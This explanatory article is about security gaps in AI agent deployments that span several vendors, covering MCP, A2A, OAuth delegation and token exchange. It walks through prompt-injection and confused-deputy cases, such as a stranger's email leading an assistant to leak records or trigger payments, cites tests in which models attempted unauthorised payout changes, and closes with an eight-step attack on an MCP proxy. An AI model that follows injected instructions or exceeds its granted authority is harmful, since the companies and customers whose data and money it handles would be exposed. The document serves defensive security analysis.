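# Security gaps between platforms in AI deployments: agent handoffs, external API calls and the attack surface they create

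## What crosses a boundary when an AI agent works on several platforms?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as searching a mailbox or opening a support ticket, by calling tools. The agents that companies use seldom stay inside one system. The model comes from one vendor, the software around it comes from another, and the mail, documents and customer records the agent needs are on platforms run by several more companies. A platform here means a system with its own operator, accounts and access rules. A boundary is any point where a request, a credential or a piece of data passes between components that are controlled by different parties or trusted to different degrees.

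The example here is a fictional but ordinary company. Its support staff use an assistant that its developers built with an open-source framework and run on one cloud. When an employee asks about a customer, the assistant calls a language model through a gateway, a service that routes, checks and logs requests between agents and the models or tools they call. The assistant reads mail on one business platform and customer records on another, and writes its findings into a ticket system. Billing questions go to an agent that a different vendor runs.

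### Tools, connectors and protocols

A language model only produces text, and the program around it turns some of that text into action. The program first sends the model the company's standing instructions, the employee's question and a list of tools. The model replies with either an answer or the name of a tool and the arguments for it. If the model names a tool, the program calls it, adds whatever the tool returns to the text, and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces an answer or the program stops the loop.

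Many tool calls lead to an API call. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a platform accepts from other programs, and an API call is one such request, usually with a credential attached. An agent reads from or acts in another platform through an integration called a connector. Developers can write a connector by hand for each platform or use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data.

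The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host, its clients and the servers they connect to. The host, here the assistant application, creates one client for each server. Each server offers tools or data, and may be a small program on the same machine or a remote service run by a vendor. By design, each server receives only the context it needs, while the host keeps the full conversation and controls what passes between servers.

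The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes a simple exchange. The client requests a list of tools from the server, which returns a name, a description in ordinary language and an argument schema for each one. The model picks a tool based on the tool description, the client sends the call, and the server returns a tool result, which goes to the model. In the specification's example, the tool looks up the weather and returns three lines about New York.

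The server's operator supplies two texts that the model reads, one before the call and one after it. The specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call, but does not require it, so an application can leave this option out.

Since the version of July 28, 2026, every request in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is self-contained. That version removed the session that had tied a client to one copy of a server, and it put the names of the operation and the tool in the request's headers, so a gateway can act on them without reading the body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to keep data between calls, such as a half-filled shopping basket, returns an identifier, which the model passes back as an argument in the next call. The identifier doesn't grant access by itself, so an authenticated server should check the caller's authorization on every call.

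Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for communication between agents. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, explains that MCP covers how an agent uses a tool, while A2A covers how one agent delegates work to another. Delegating a task in this way, with some authority to do it, is called a handoff.

In the example, the billing vendor publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed web address that lists what its agent does, where to reach it and how to authenticate. Anyone should be able to read the card, but the address that accepts work requires a credential. When the assistant sends a message, the billing agent opens a task, reports its progress through a set of defined states, and returns an artifact, such as a corrected invoice. It can also pause the task to ask for more input or authorization.

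Throughout the exchange, the assistant cannot see the billing agent's model, its memory or the tools it calls. For a long job, the assistant can register a web address where the billing agent sends updates. The assistant then supplies a credential that the billing agent must present when it sends them, so credentials can cross this boundary in both directions.

### An ordinary OAuth grant

Before the assistant can read anyone's mail, it needs permission that the mail platform will recognise. The crude way is to hand over a password. Hardt (2012) explained in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* that the application then has to store the password and gains far more access than it needs, and that the owner cannot cut off one application without changing the password for all of them. OAuth is a standard that lets a user authorise one application to act in another with a credential made for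 that purpose instead of a password.

Besides the assistant and the mail platform, two services take part: an authorization server, which issues access tokens, and an identity provider, through which the company's employees sign in to their applications. The mail vendor runs the authorization server in this example, but a separate company can run it. The usual grant works as follows.

1. The developers register the assistant with the authorization server. The assistant receives an identifier and a secret of its own, and the developers give a return address for replies.
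2. An employee clicks "connect mail". The assistant sends the employee's browser to the authorization server, along with its identifier, its return address and the access it wants.
3. The authorization server establishes who the employee is, here by way of the company's identity provider, and shows a consent page. The employee approves. The assistant never handles the password.
4. The authorization server sends the browser back to the return address with a short-lived code. Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most, and the code works only once.
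5. The assistant sends the code and its own secret straight to the authorization server, outside the browser.
6. The authorization server checks that the code, the secret and the return address belong together. It then issues an access token, and often a refresh token as well.
7. The assistant attaches the access token to each API call. The mail platform validates the token and returns the mail.
8. When the access token expires (after an hour, in Hardt's sample response), the assistant presents the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token. The employee need not be there.

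An access token is a credential that lets its holder call an API within stated limits until it expires or someone revokes it. The refresh token never goes to the mail platform. It is used only to obtain more access tokens, which makes it more valuable to a thief than an access token.

A token's scope limits the kinds of action it permits, such as reading mail but not sending it. The authorization server may grant a narrower scope than the application asked for. A token's audience is the service the authorization server issued it for, and no other service should accept it. Audience matters because one authorization server can issue tokens for many services.

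The Model Context Protocol (MCP) builds on the same mechanisms. *Authorization* (2026) requires a client to name the server it wants a token for, and requires the server to refuse any token issued for a different server. The client sends the token with every HTTP request as a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it. Authorization is optional in MCP, so these rules apply only where a developer has chosen to support it.

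In two common variants, the employee doesn't click on a consent page. In one, an application uses its own identifier and secret to request a token, then acts as itself rather than on behalf of an employee. In the other, an administrator approves a connector for everyone. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes this arrangement for Anthropic's own products. The administrator authorizes the connector once, employees inherit access through their groups at the identity provider, and the connection is in place when they first log in.

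### The support assistant, boundary by boundary

Prompt injection is one of two kinds of harm that recur at these crossings. An attacker places text where a model will read it, and the model follows it as an instruction. This works because models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has embedded in a web page, email or calendar event, as the Model Context Protocol project (2026) wrote in March.

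Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system. When an agent does it, the transfer can look like normal work, such as posting a ticket comment that contains another customer's record.

The table sets out the example in full. Real deployments will differ in the details, particularly in whose token the assistant uses where.

| Boundary | Who controls each side | Credential | Instructions and data | Identity of the user | Log entries |
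|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee and assistant | The company runs the assistant; an outside identity provider handles sign-in | Proof of sign-in | Question in, answer out | Name and groups | Sign-in at the provider, question at the assistant |
| Assistant and cloud | The company controls the code; the cloud operator controls the machines | Cloud account keys, plus stored copies of the assistant's other credentials | Everything the assistant processes | Whatever the assistant stores | The cloud's activity log |
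| Assistant, gateway and model | The company runs the gateway; a vendor runs the model | A key for the gateway, then the company's key for the model | Out: standing instructions, question, mail, records. Back: answers and tool calls | None, unless the company adds it | One at the gateway, one at the model vendor |
| Assistant and mail platform | Company; mail vendor | The employee's access token, read-only scope | Out: a search. Back: messages, many of them from strangers | The employee, through the token | The mail vendor's access log |
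| Assistant and customer records (over MCP) | Company; records vendor | An access token with the records server as its audience | Out: tool calls. Back: tool descriptions and results | The employee, through the token | One on each side |
| Assistant and ticket system | Company; ticket vendor | The assistant's own token, with permission to write | Out: ticket text. Back: confirmation | None; the assistant appears as author | The ticket vendor's log |
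| Assistant and billing agent (over A2A) | Company; billing vendor | A credential that the billing vendor accepts from the company | Out: the question and customer details. Back: task states and an artifact | Only what the message states | One on each side, none for the billing agent's internal steps |

Instructions and data share a column because both reach the model as text in one long input. A stranger's email has less authority than the company's standing instructions, but nothing in the form of the text guarantees that the model will treat them differently. An assistant that follows instructions in the stranger's email becomes a confused deputy, a program that is tricked into misusing its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority.

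The employee's identity also becomes harder to verify with each handoff. The mail platform can tie each request to a person, but the ticket system can identify only the assistant, and the billing agent has to rely on the unverified identity given in the message. Passing the employee's authority on to later systems would require something like token exchange, in which a service trades the token it holds for one that suits the next service.

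The table omits the framework's maintainers, who receive nothing at run time. However, they control code that runs inside the assistant and handles every credential in the third column, and they can change that code with each software update.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) divides the parties involved in hosted agents in general in much the same way, into the cloud operator, the model provider, the agent provider, the tool providers and the users. Its example is a financial-compliance application in which one agent summarises employee data and queries a second agent, which calls a fraud-scoring API and a database of regulations. Neither agent hosts its own model. The paper's threat model treats outside models, tools and peer agents as untrusted until verified, which is a stricter rule than the fictional company follows.

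The log entries are scattered too. MCP now standardizes the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier, a label that travels with a request. According to the project's notes on the July version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), one trace can follow a tool call from the host through the server to whatever the server calls next. That helps only if every party passes the label on and shares its records.

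### How widespread such deployments are

Surveys in 2026 suggest that at least a large minority of big companies use agents. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. KPMG US's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* for the third quarter (2026) used a broader measure and found that 62% of organisations were building, testing or deploying agents. It also found that 25% had deployed multi-agent systems, compared with 6% in the previous two quarters. Such a steep rise in three months may partly reflect who answered or how they understood the term.

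None of these figures covers deployments like the support assistant, which mix vendors and hand work to an outside agent. The nearest evidence is about where agents come from. Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* (2026) reports on a late-2025 survey of 1,050 IT leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. On average, their organisations ran 12 agents and 957 applications, and only 27% of the applications were integrated with one another. About 70% of the agents came prebuilt or embedded in a vendor's platform, and the organisations built the rest. Half of the agents worked in isolation. Salesforce sells integration software and so has an interest in the problem, but Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* (2026) also found that mixing was the most common approach, with 47% of organisations combining off-the-shelf agents with components of their own.

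The protocols have spread quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic's directory for its Claude models listed more than 950 MCP servers, which millions of people used every day. Developers were downloading MCP's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, but automated builds inflate that number, and it is a poor measure of how many companies seriously use the protocol. Ghumare counts more than 150 organisations that support A2A, though support can mean anything from a public endorsement to a working handoff.

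## Why do gaps open between systems that are each secure on their own?

The confused deputy problem predates AI agents. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable code, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on how people used the programming language in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in that directory.

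The billing records were in SYSX too. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The operating system had checked the identity of the caller, which was the compiler, and the compiler had the right to write in SYSX. Checking the user's rights instead would have protected the billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from writing statistics, because users had no right to write to the statistics file either. The compiler also could not usefully check file names, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and a list of forbidden files would have needed an update whenever Tymshare added a sensitive one.

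Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and could not indicate which one a request relied on. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and permit its use. A user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without access to the billing file would not have a capability for that file.

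Hardy also points out that the code for the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when Tymshare added the licence for an unrelated purpose. To notice the danger, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

### The same mistake with more connectors

Like the compiler, the support assistant holds authority from several sources. Suppose a stranger's email contains text telling the assistant to copy another customer's record into the stranger's ticket. If the model follows that instruction, the records platform receives a valid token from an employee who may read the record, and the ticket system receives one from an assistant that may write tickets. Both checks pass, as the operating system's check did at Tymshare.

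*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences between AI agents and Hardy's case. A model's choice is probabilistic and depends on its prompt. Authority is spread over a chain of people, agents and services. The hostile request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool result, whereas Hardy's compiler received an explicit command.

In the paper's example, a user authorises one agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, and an email there contains text requesting a payment. The agent hands the request to a finance agent without passing on the read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can authenticate the caller, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email started the request. An MCP server can also become a confused deputy if it uses its own credentials for whatever a caller requests.

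*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the attack more narrowly, as an agent using its own permission to access a resource that the user who started the task is not allowed to access. In its example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary. That definition does not cover the stranger's email, because the employee who started that task may be allowed to read the record. The stranger is the one without authority, and neither platform's access rules have an entry for whoever wrote a piece of text.

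Common agent software doesn't close this gap by default. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the agent frameworks LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three let developers limit which tools an agent can call, but none checks by default whether the values in a call, such as the account that will receive a payment, are acceptable. In a test with a mock payment system, LangChain ran a call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. A check against a list of approved accounts stopped the same call. The check worked because the operator had written the list and the model could not change it.

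Models vary widely in how often they would issue such a call. In a related test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic found that cheaper models, of the kind suited to high-volume work, attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for flagship models.

### Seven approvals, twelve paths

Even when the values in each call are checked, a combination of acceptable calls can still cause harm. Suppose the company lets the assistant read four systems (mail, customer records, documents and calendars) and send to three others (the ticket system, the billing agent and a chat channel shared with a partner firm). That takes seven approvals, one per system, but data from any of the four can now leave through any of the three, which makes 12 paths out.

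If an assistant needs a separate approval for each system it reads from and each system it sends messages to, *r* sources and *s* destinations require *r* + *s* approvals but create *r* × *s* paths for data. With four sources and three destinations, seven approvals create 12 paths, and an eighth approval, for one more destination, adds four. The person who grants it sees a request to send messages to one system and probably has no list of the systems the assistant can read.

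Most of the twelve paths are harmless, and the company built the assistant for some of them, such as passing customer details to the billing agent. A reviewer might have objected to others, such as the path from internal documents to the partner's channel, but nobody reviewed them. The count also leaves out longer routes, in which one agent writes to a system and another agent reads from it.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives a formal account of the problem and a rule against it called composition closure. Muruaga's "scope" is broader than the OAuth term. It has four parts: the resources *R* that an agent may use, the action types *A* it may perform, the classes of data *D* it may handle, and a set *X* of pairs of action types that may not both occur in one session. A gateway outside the model enforces the rule:

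1. The agent proposes an action, and the gateway assigns it a type, such as "read" or "send externally".
2. The gateway checks the action against *R*, *A* and *D*.
3. It compares the type with those the session has already used. If the new type completes a pair in *X*, the gateway refuses the action.
4. Otherwise it records the type and lets the action through.

If a prohibited outcome requires both reading and external sending, the gateway records whichever happens first and refuses the other, so no sequence of admitted actions can produce the outcome. This holds if *X* covers every prohibited outcome, the gateway handles actions one at a time, and *X* stays the same throughout the session. A user can declare at the start that a task needs both actions in a prohibited pair, which lifts that prohibition for the session.

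Prohibiting pairs of actions doesn't prevent every leak. An agent could read a confidential document, write its contents somewhere else and then send them to an internal recipient. A company that prohibited any two of those actions together would block a lot of ordinary office work, so Muruaga adds prohibitions on ordered sequences of three or more action types. The gateway refuses any action that would complete a prohibited sequence, even if the agent has done other things in between.

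Handoffs need a further rule, since a delegate could otherwise do what its delegator may not. Muruaga combines the delegator's scope with the scope of the delegate's own role:

(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The delegate gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes and must follow every prohibition in either. This is a form of attenuation, which narrows authority at each handoff so that a delegate never has more than its delegator.

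Each resource also has a weight for the damage its misuse could do, and each agent has a damage budget. An agent's blast radius is the set of resources in its scope whose weight fits within its remaining budget. Suppose the first agent has used 0.3 of a budget of 0.8, so it can reach resources weighing up to 0.5. It hands a task to a second agent with a budget of 0.6, which inherits the 0.3 already used and can reach only resources weighing up to 0.3.

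Scopes and budgets never grow along a delegation chain, and the amount used never falls. So a delegate's blast radius always lies within its delegator's, a property that Muruaga calls blast radius monotonicity. This limits what an attacker gains by taking over a delegate. But the radius doesn't necessarily shrink, so an agent that starts with too much authority can pass all of it on.

### How well composition closure works

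Muruaga tested enforcement by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, so the results don't depend on whether a model would have followed the injected instructions. On the benchmark InjecAgent, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, which is roughly what the theorem guarantees when *X* is complete. When Muruaga removed one pair from *X*, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. On another benchmark, the gateway let two data-export tools through because a classifier had labelled them as writing data rather than sending it externally.

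So the protection is only as good as the list of prohibited pairs and the labels on the tools. Similarly, *ChainCaps* (2026), which attaches limits to the data itself, reports that the quality of the tool descriptions limited its effectiveness more than the enforcement rules did.

InjecAgent also contains 510 attacks that do direct harm instead of stealing data, and 60.4% of those still succeeded. They needed only a single permitted action, so there was no combination to prohibit. On AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and chat tasks, exfiltration fell from 75–100% to zero. With the restrictions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed users' tasks 8.6 percentage points less often when Muruaga simulated a human approving high-impact actions, and 13.9 points less often without those approvals.

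The benchmarks are synthetic, and Muruaga designed the adaptive attacks. The gateway also doesn't keep the action types after a session ends, so an attacker can have the agent read in one session and send in the next.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor which ignores the content and quantity of data cannot prevent a leak to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. If customers can read their own tickets, the ticket system is such a destination. The company can't block the flow of data from customer records to tickets without making the assistant useless, so something has to examine what the assistant puts in a ticket.

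Computer scientists knew long before AI agents that secure systems can become insecure when combined. Gong and Qian (1993), in *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, studied how to connect secure systems without losing either security or useful access. They proved that most versions of this problem are NP-complete even for systems with very simple access controls, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently. They also showed that companies could build secure connections step by step. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, showed that two programs can each satisfy a widely used condition against leaks and still form an insecure system when they run in parallel.

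*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a minimal example. Two agents each have a different capability, and a forbidden outcome requires both, so each agent passes a safety check alone but the pair fails. Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new. In 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that depended jointly on several others. Such dependencies are therefore common, but the figure is little evidence of how often the result is dangerous.

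Vetting components separately can miss the gaps between them. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) argues that a reviewer who examines an agent's skills (add-ons that give it new abilities) one at a time cannot observe behaviour that exists only when two of them work together.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, makes the argument informally in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). He warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make the agent fetch the private data and send it out.

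The count of paths covers only the first and last of these. Untrusted content lets an attacker start the transfer, and one source is enough. In the example, strangers can write to the company's mailbox, so they can use all twelve paths, including those that begin in the calendar.

Vendors had promptly fixed almost all of the examples that Willison collected, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. That works inside a vendor's own product, but when users combine tools from several makers, which MCP encourages, no vendor can block every route. Willison advises users to avoid combining all three parts of the trifecta. That is hard for a support assistant, which has to read strangers' mail, look up customers and send replies. The trifecta also covers only data theft, and an agent that lacks one of the three parts can still delete files or pay the wrong account.

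### What gets lost on the way across

An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly opens with an agent that asks other agents to book a meeting, summarise a financial report and email the highlights. In most current systems, according to the article, nobody explicitly authorised the email agent to read the report. The first agent in effect passed on its own access with its request. The logs don't help much, because agents that share a service account look the same in them, and the original user may not appear at all.

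Systems can lose track of a text's origin just as easily. The mail platform records who sent a message, but the model receives the message as just another part of its input. The problem gets worse if the assistant copies part of the email into a ticket. The ticket system lists the assistant as the author, so another agent that reads the ticket sees an outsider's words attributed to a fellow agent. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind a prompt.

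Systems also usually pass on a permission without the purpose it was granted for. An employee may let an agent read a report to summarise it for the finance director, but a token that permits reading the report works just as well for an agent that will send selected figures to an outside charting service. *DelegateGuard* tries to keep these uses distinct by turning the user's authorization into a grant that names a purpose and the permitted destinations. Delegates can only narrow that grant.

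Finally, the systems often have no common log. The O'Reilly article describes a compliance team that asks why a customer received a particular message. Four agents and two protocols may have been involved, and if none of them logged the handoffs, the team can identify the system that sent the message but not the decision behind it. The article's author is developing a protocol for this problem and so has a stake in it, but the account is consistent with the support assistant's separate logs.

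### Boundary failure or ordinary bug?

In a boundary failure, each product behaves as specified, but the combination is still unsafe. If a product violates its own specification, that is an ordinary bug, even if the attacker reached it through an integration. The distinction matters because blaming the gap between products is convenient for vendors, as it suggests that no product is at fault.

The October 2026 flaws in Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents, show why the distinction matters. *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes four flaws that IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, disclosed on October 28. Two scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and required no account. One let attackers bypass authentication, and the other, which IBM linked to the listing of tools over MCP, let them run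 code on the server. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) therefore treats the two as a lesson about MCP.

The details point to a fault in Langflow itself, whose automatic login gave visitors full administrative rights without a password. The setting was on by default, although a description in the code warned that it was only for development. Intruder's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026) records an earlier flaw in the same login, published in July. Trent explains that the earlier fixes shortened the life of the login tokens but still let anonymous visitors obtain them. Attackers could reach the fault through MCP, but it was in Langflow alone. Version 1.13.0 fixed it, and the platforms connected to Langflow needed no repairs.

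Trent's claims about the consequences are better supported. Langflow servers commonly hold model keys and credentials for internal systems, so an ordinary bug in Langflow can give an attacker access to several other systems. Another of the four flaws exposed credentials to users with an account.

The remaining flaw is a mixed case. Someone with a low-privileged account could get Langflow's built-in assistant to write code that ran operating system commands on the server. The assistant was a confused deputy, because it let the user draw on authority that the account lacked. But the whole path lay inside Langflow, whose scan of the generated code let dangerous patterns through, so by the test the flaw is a bug. Hardy's compiler, by contrast, was a boundary failure even though one company ran everything. The compiler and the operating system each worked as their designers intended, but the billing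 records were still lost. A boundary failure requires a change in trust between two components, which can belong to the same company.

Willison cites an attack in which GitHub's official MCP server supplied the whole trifecta by itself: it could read public issues that anyone can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read. GitHub could restrict that combination in its own server, but it could not stop a user from assembling the same combination from three vendors' tools.

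The test's weak point is the phrase "as specified", because vendors write their own specifications. A vendor could turn almost any bug into a boundary failure by documenting it, and Langflow's automatic login, with its warning in the code, comes close to this. It therefore also helps to ask whether one party could have closed the gap alone without blocking legitimate use. Langflow could, and did, by turning the login off by default. The agent frameworks are harder to judge. Their documented design leaves authorization to the developer, which is why Mellafe Zuvic reports no vulnerability in them. A framework's maintainers cannot know which payout accounts a merchant trusts, but they could make the framework refuse every payment until the developer supplies a list of trusted accounts.

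## Whose authority does a request carry after an agent passes it on?

Suppose Maria, who works in support at the fictional company, asks the assistant to correct a customer's invoice. The assistant hands the task to the billing agent, which has to change an entry in an invoice ledger on a third company's platform. Maria's request reaches the ledger through two handoffs, and the ledger needs some basis for accepting or rejecting the change.

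The ordinary OAuth grant covers a user who approves one application. According to O'Reilly's article on delegation, when that application passes work to another agent, the second agent either reuses the original token, which permits too much, or has no token for the user. An agent without a user token can still get access through its own account. In a third method, a standard since 2020, each agent exchanges the token it received for a new one.

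### A shared service account

A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. Suppose the billing vendor runs several agents and gives them one service account at the ledger. The ledger can verify that a request comes from the billing vendor, but not which agent sent it or whether Maria asked for it. Its log records the same account name for every correction. To find out who asked for a particular correction, an investigator would have to match its timestamp against the billing vendor's logs and then the assistant's, if both still exist.

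The account needs enough access for every task that any of those agents performs for anyone. Anyone who steals its credential has all of that access until someone changes the credential. Even without a theft, an employee who has no right to correct invoices can ask the agent to do it, and the ledger will check the account's rights instead of the employee's, which is the mistake Hardy described at Tymshare.

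Still, passing the user's full authority down the chain isn't always better. In an example from O'Reilly, a payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to carry it out. Only the banking agent needs permission to move money. The payer and the bookkeeping agent need to prove that they're allowed to make the request, and a shared account can't show that the payer is allowed to.

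### The user's token, forwarded unchanged

The assistant could instead give Maria's token to the billing agent, which would include it when calling the ledger. With this approach, called token passthrough, the ledger would receive Maria's name and permissions but nothing to identify the two agents. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that the final service's log may attribute such requests to the wrong source. An intermediate server may also be unable to tell its own clients apart, because it can't necessarily read a token that another service's authorization server issued.

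A thief gains more from a forwarded token than from one that stays in one place. Every service on the path has held a copy, so someone who breaks into the billing agent can steal a token with all the access Maria originally approved. The thief can also send it directly to the final API, bypassing any rate limits, request checks or monitoring on the server in the middle.

Passthrough also requires either that the ledger accept a token the authorization server issued for another service, or that the token was valid at several services from the start. Audience restriction is meant to prevent both.

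### One token for one service

*Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, 2020) standardised a way for a client to tell the authorization server where it will use a token. The client adds the service's address to its request, and the server puts a matching audience into the token, usually in a signed field, or claim, called "aud". Other services should refuse the token, so a service that receives it legitimately can't use it anywhere else.

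In one example, a user approves access to a calendar and a contacts list in one step. The client first requests a token for the calendar alone, and later uses its refresh token to get a separate one for the contacts. An attacker who breaks into the calendar service can't use the token found there to access the contacts service. But the refresh token covers both services, so separate tokens don't help if the attacker breaks into the client.

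The standard lets a client request one token for several services, but Campbell and colleagues discourage it. Any of those services could use the token to access the others, and each scope in the token applies at all of them. When many customers share a server, they also recommend including the part that identifies the customer in the address. Otherwise one customer might use a token to reach another's data.

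An authorization server should apply the restriction, but the standard doesn't require it to. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification has stricter audience rules, which clients must follow even if the authorization server doesn't support the feature. It also forbids a server to "accept or transit any other tokens". MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server that needs another company's API to become an OAuth client there and obtain a separate token. The ban applies even to a server that only relays requests, partly because, according to the project, such a server may need security controls later, and these are easier to add if its tokens were separate from the start.

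Audience restriction doesn't help if a server skips the audience check. Even with the check, someone who steals a token for the ledger can still use it there.

### Two handoffs with token exchange

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), defined how a service requests an exchange and what it receives in reply. Assume, generously for a chain of several companies, that everyone in the example accepts tokens from one authorization server. The first handoff then works like this:

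1. Maria signs in, and the assistant receives a token with itself as the audience.
2. The assistant sends that token to the authorization server as the "subject token", which identifies the person it is working for. It adds a token of its own, the "actor token", and states which service it wants to call and with what scope.
3. The authorization server validates both tokens, applies its policy and issues a new token for the billing agent.

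The billing agent does the same before it calls the ledger. The three tokens might contain the following.

| Claim | Maria's original token | After the first handoff | After the second handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject ("sub") | Maria | Maria | Maria |
| Audience ("aud") | Assistant | Billing agent | Invoice ledger |
| Scope | Read customer records; read and correct invoices | Read and correct invoices | Correct invoices |
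| Expiry ("exp") | 11:00 | 10:15 | 10:07 |
| Actor ("act") | None | Assistant | Billing agent, with the assistant nested inside |

The ledger can now identify the billing agent as the one acting and Maria as the person it acts for, and it can log both. If the authorization server issues the last token at 10:06, anyone who steals it has at most one minute to correct invoices in Maria's name. Jones and colleagues also use a one-minute lifetime in one of their examples.

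The table shows delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity. The standard also allows impersonation. If the billing agent sends Maria's token without an actor token, the new token identifies only Maria, and the ledger can't distinguish the agent from her. So even if a vendor's product supports token exchange, the agent may not be identifiable in the logs.

### What the "act" claim leaves out

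The last token shows that the task went through the assistant, but the ledger may not use that fact to decide on access. Under the standard, it must consider only the token's main claims and the current actor, which is the billing agent; earlier actors are "informational only". If the company discovers at 10:05 that an attacker controls the assistant, the ledger can't cite the assistant's presence in the last token as a reason to refuse it. The authorization server would have to refuse the exchange before issuing that token.

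The nested entries also contain only identities. They don't preserve the audience or expiry of earlier tokens, and there is no record of the scope Maria originally approved.

The scope in the table narrows at each step because the example's authorization server has a policy of narrowing it. Jones and colleagues suggest limited scopes and short lifetimes to protect against abuse, but they don't require the new token to permit less than the old one. At the second handoff, a badly configured server could add permission to issue refunds. The ledger would receive a valid token with that permission and, as *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out, could not tell whether the agents along the way had narrowed or expanded the authority. Each deployment that uses token exchange therefore has to enforce the narrowing itself.

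The recorded history can be wrong as well. The authorization server must validate the subject token and the actor token, but the standard doesn't require it to check that they come from the same task. A hijacked agent holding tokens from two tasks could combine them and receive a properly signed token for a handoff that never happened. An optional claim, "may_act", lists who may act for the subject. It blocks anyone not on the list, but not a listed agent that misuses its permission. A false history matters mainly to auditors, since earlier actors shouldn't affect access decisions.

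An exchange normally leaves the old token valid, and revoking the old token doesn't necessarily revoke the new one. In the example, a thief could use Maria's original token until 11:00, even if the tokens exchanged for it expire sooner. The standard also lets an authorization server accept exchange requests from clients that don't authenticate. If it does, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others, which undoes much of the benefit of audience restriction.

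Liu and colleagues at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta propose a second claim to fill some of these gaps. It would hold a signed record of each handoff, including the scope granted, and no handoff could widen that scope. The delegating agent could add its own signature, and the authorization server could pause a handoff to ask the user. The proposal is an individual draft that no standards body has adopted, and it covers only chains in which each agent hands over to one other agent. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) describes the more basic problem that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent such actors across different kinds of token.

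### A proxy that relies on an old consent

A separate token for each service prevents passthrough, but it gives the server in the middle a new responsibility. Suppose the records vendor offers only an ordinary API, and another firm runs an MCP server in front of it. This proxy has registered once with the vendor's authorization server and uses that identity for all its users. MCP clients, such as the assistant, register with the proxy, and new ones can do so automatically.

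The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how an attacker can turn this arrangement into a confused deputy. Its message diagrams show two different authorization codes.

1. An employee connects the assistant through the proxy in the usual way. The vendor's consent page asks about the proxy, and the employee approves. The vendor's authorization server leaves a cookie in the browser to remember this.
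2. Later, an attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives an address under the attacker's control as the return address.
3. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts an authorization request for the new client.
4. The employee clicks, and the browser goes to the vendor's authorization server with the proxy's identity and the old cookie.
5. The authorization server finds the cookie, skips the consent page and sends a code to the proxy.
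6. The proxy trades that code for the vendor's access token, which it keeps. It then creates a code of its own for the new client.
7. The proxy sends the browser, along with this second code, to the attacker's return address.
8. The attacker trades the second code for an MCP access token and calls the proxy as the employee.

The attacker never holds the vendor's token and doesn't need it, because the proxy uses that token for anyone who presents a valid MCP token. In the vendor's log, the attack would probably look like the proxy's normal requests on behalf of this employee.

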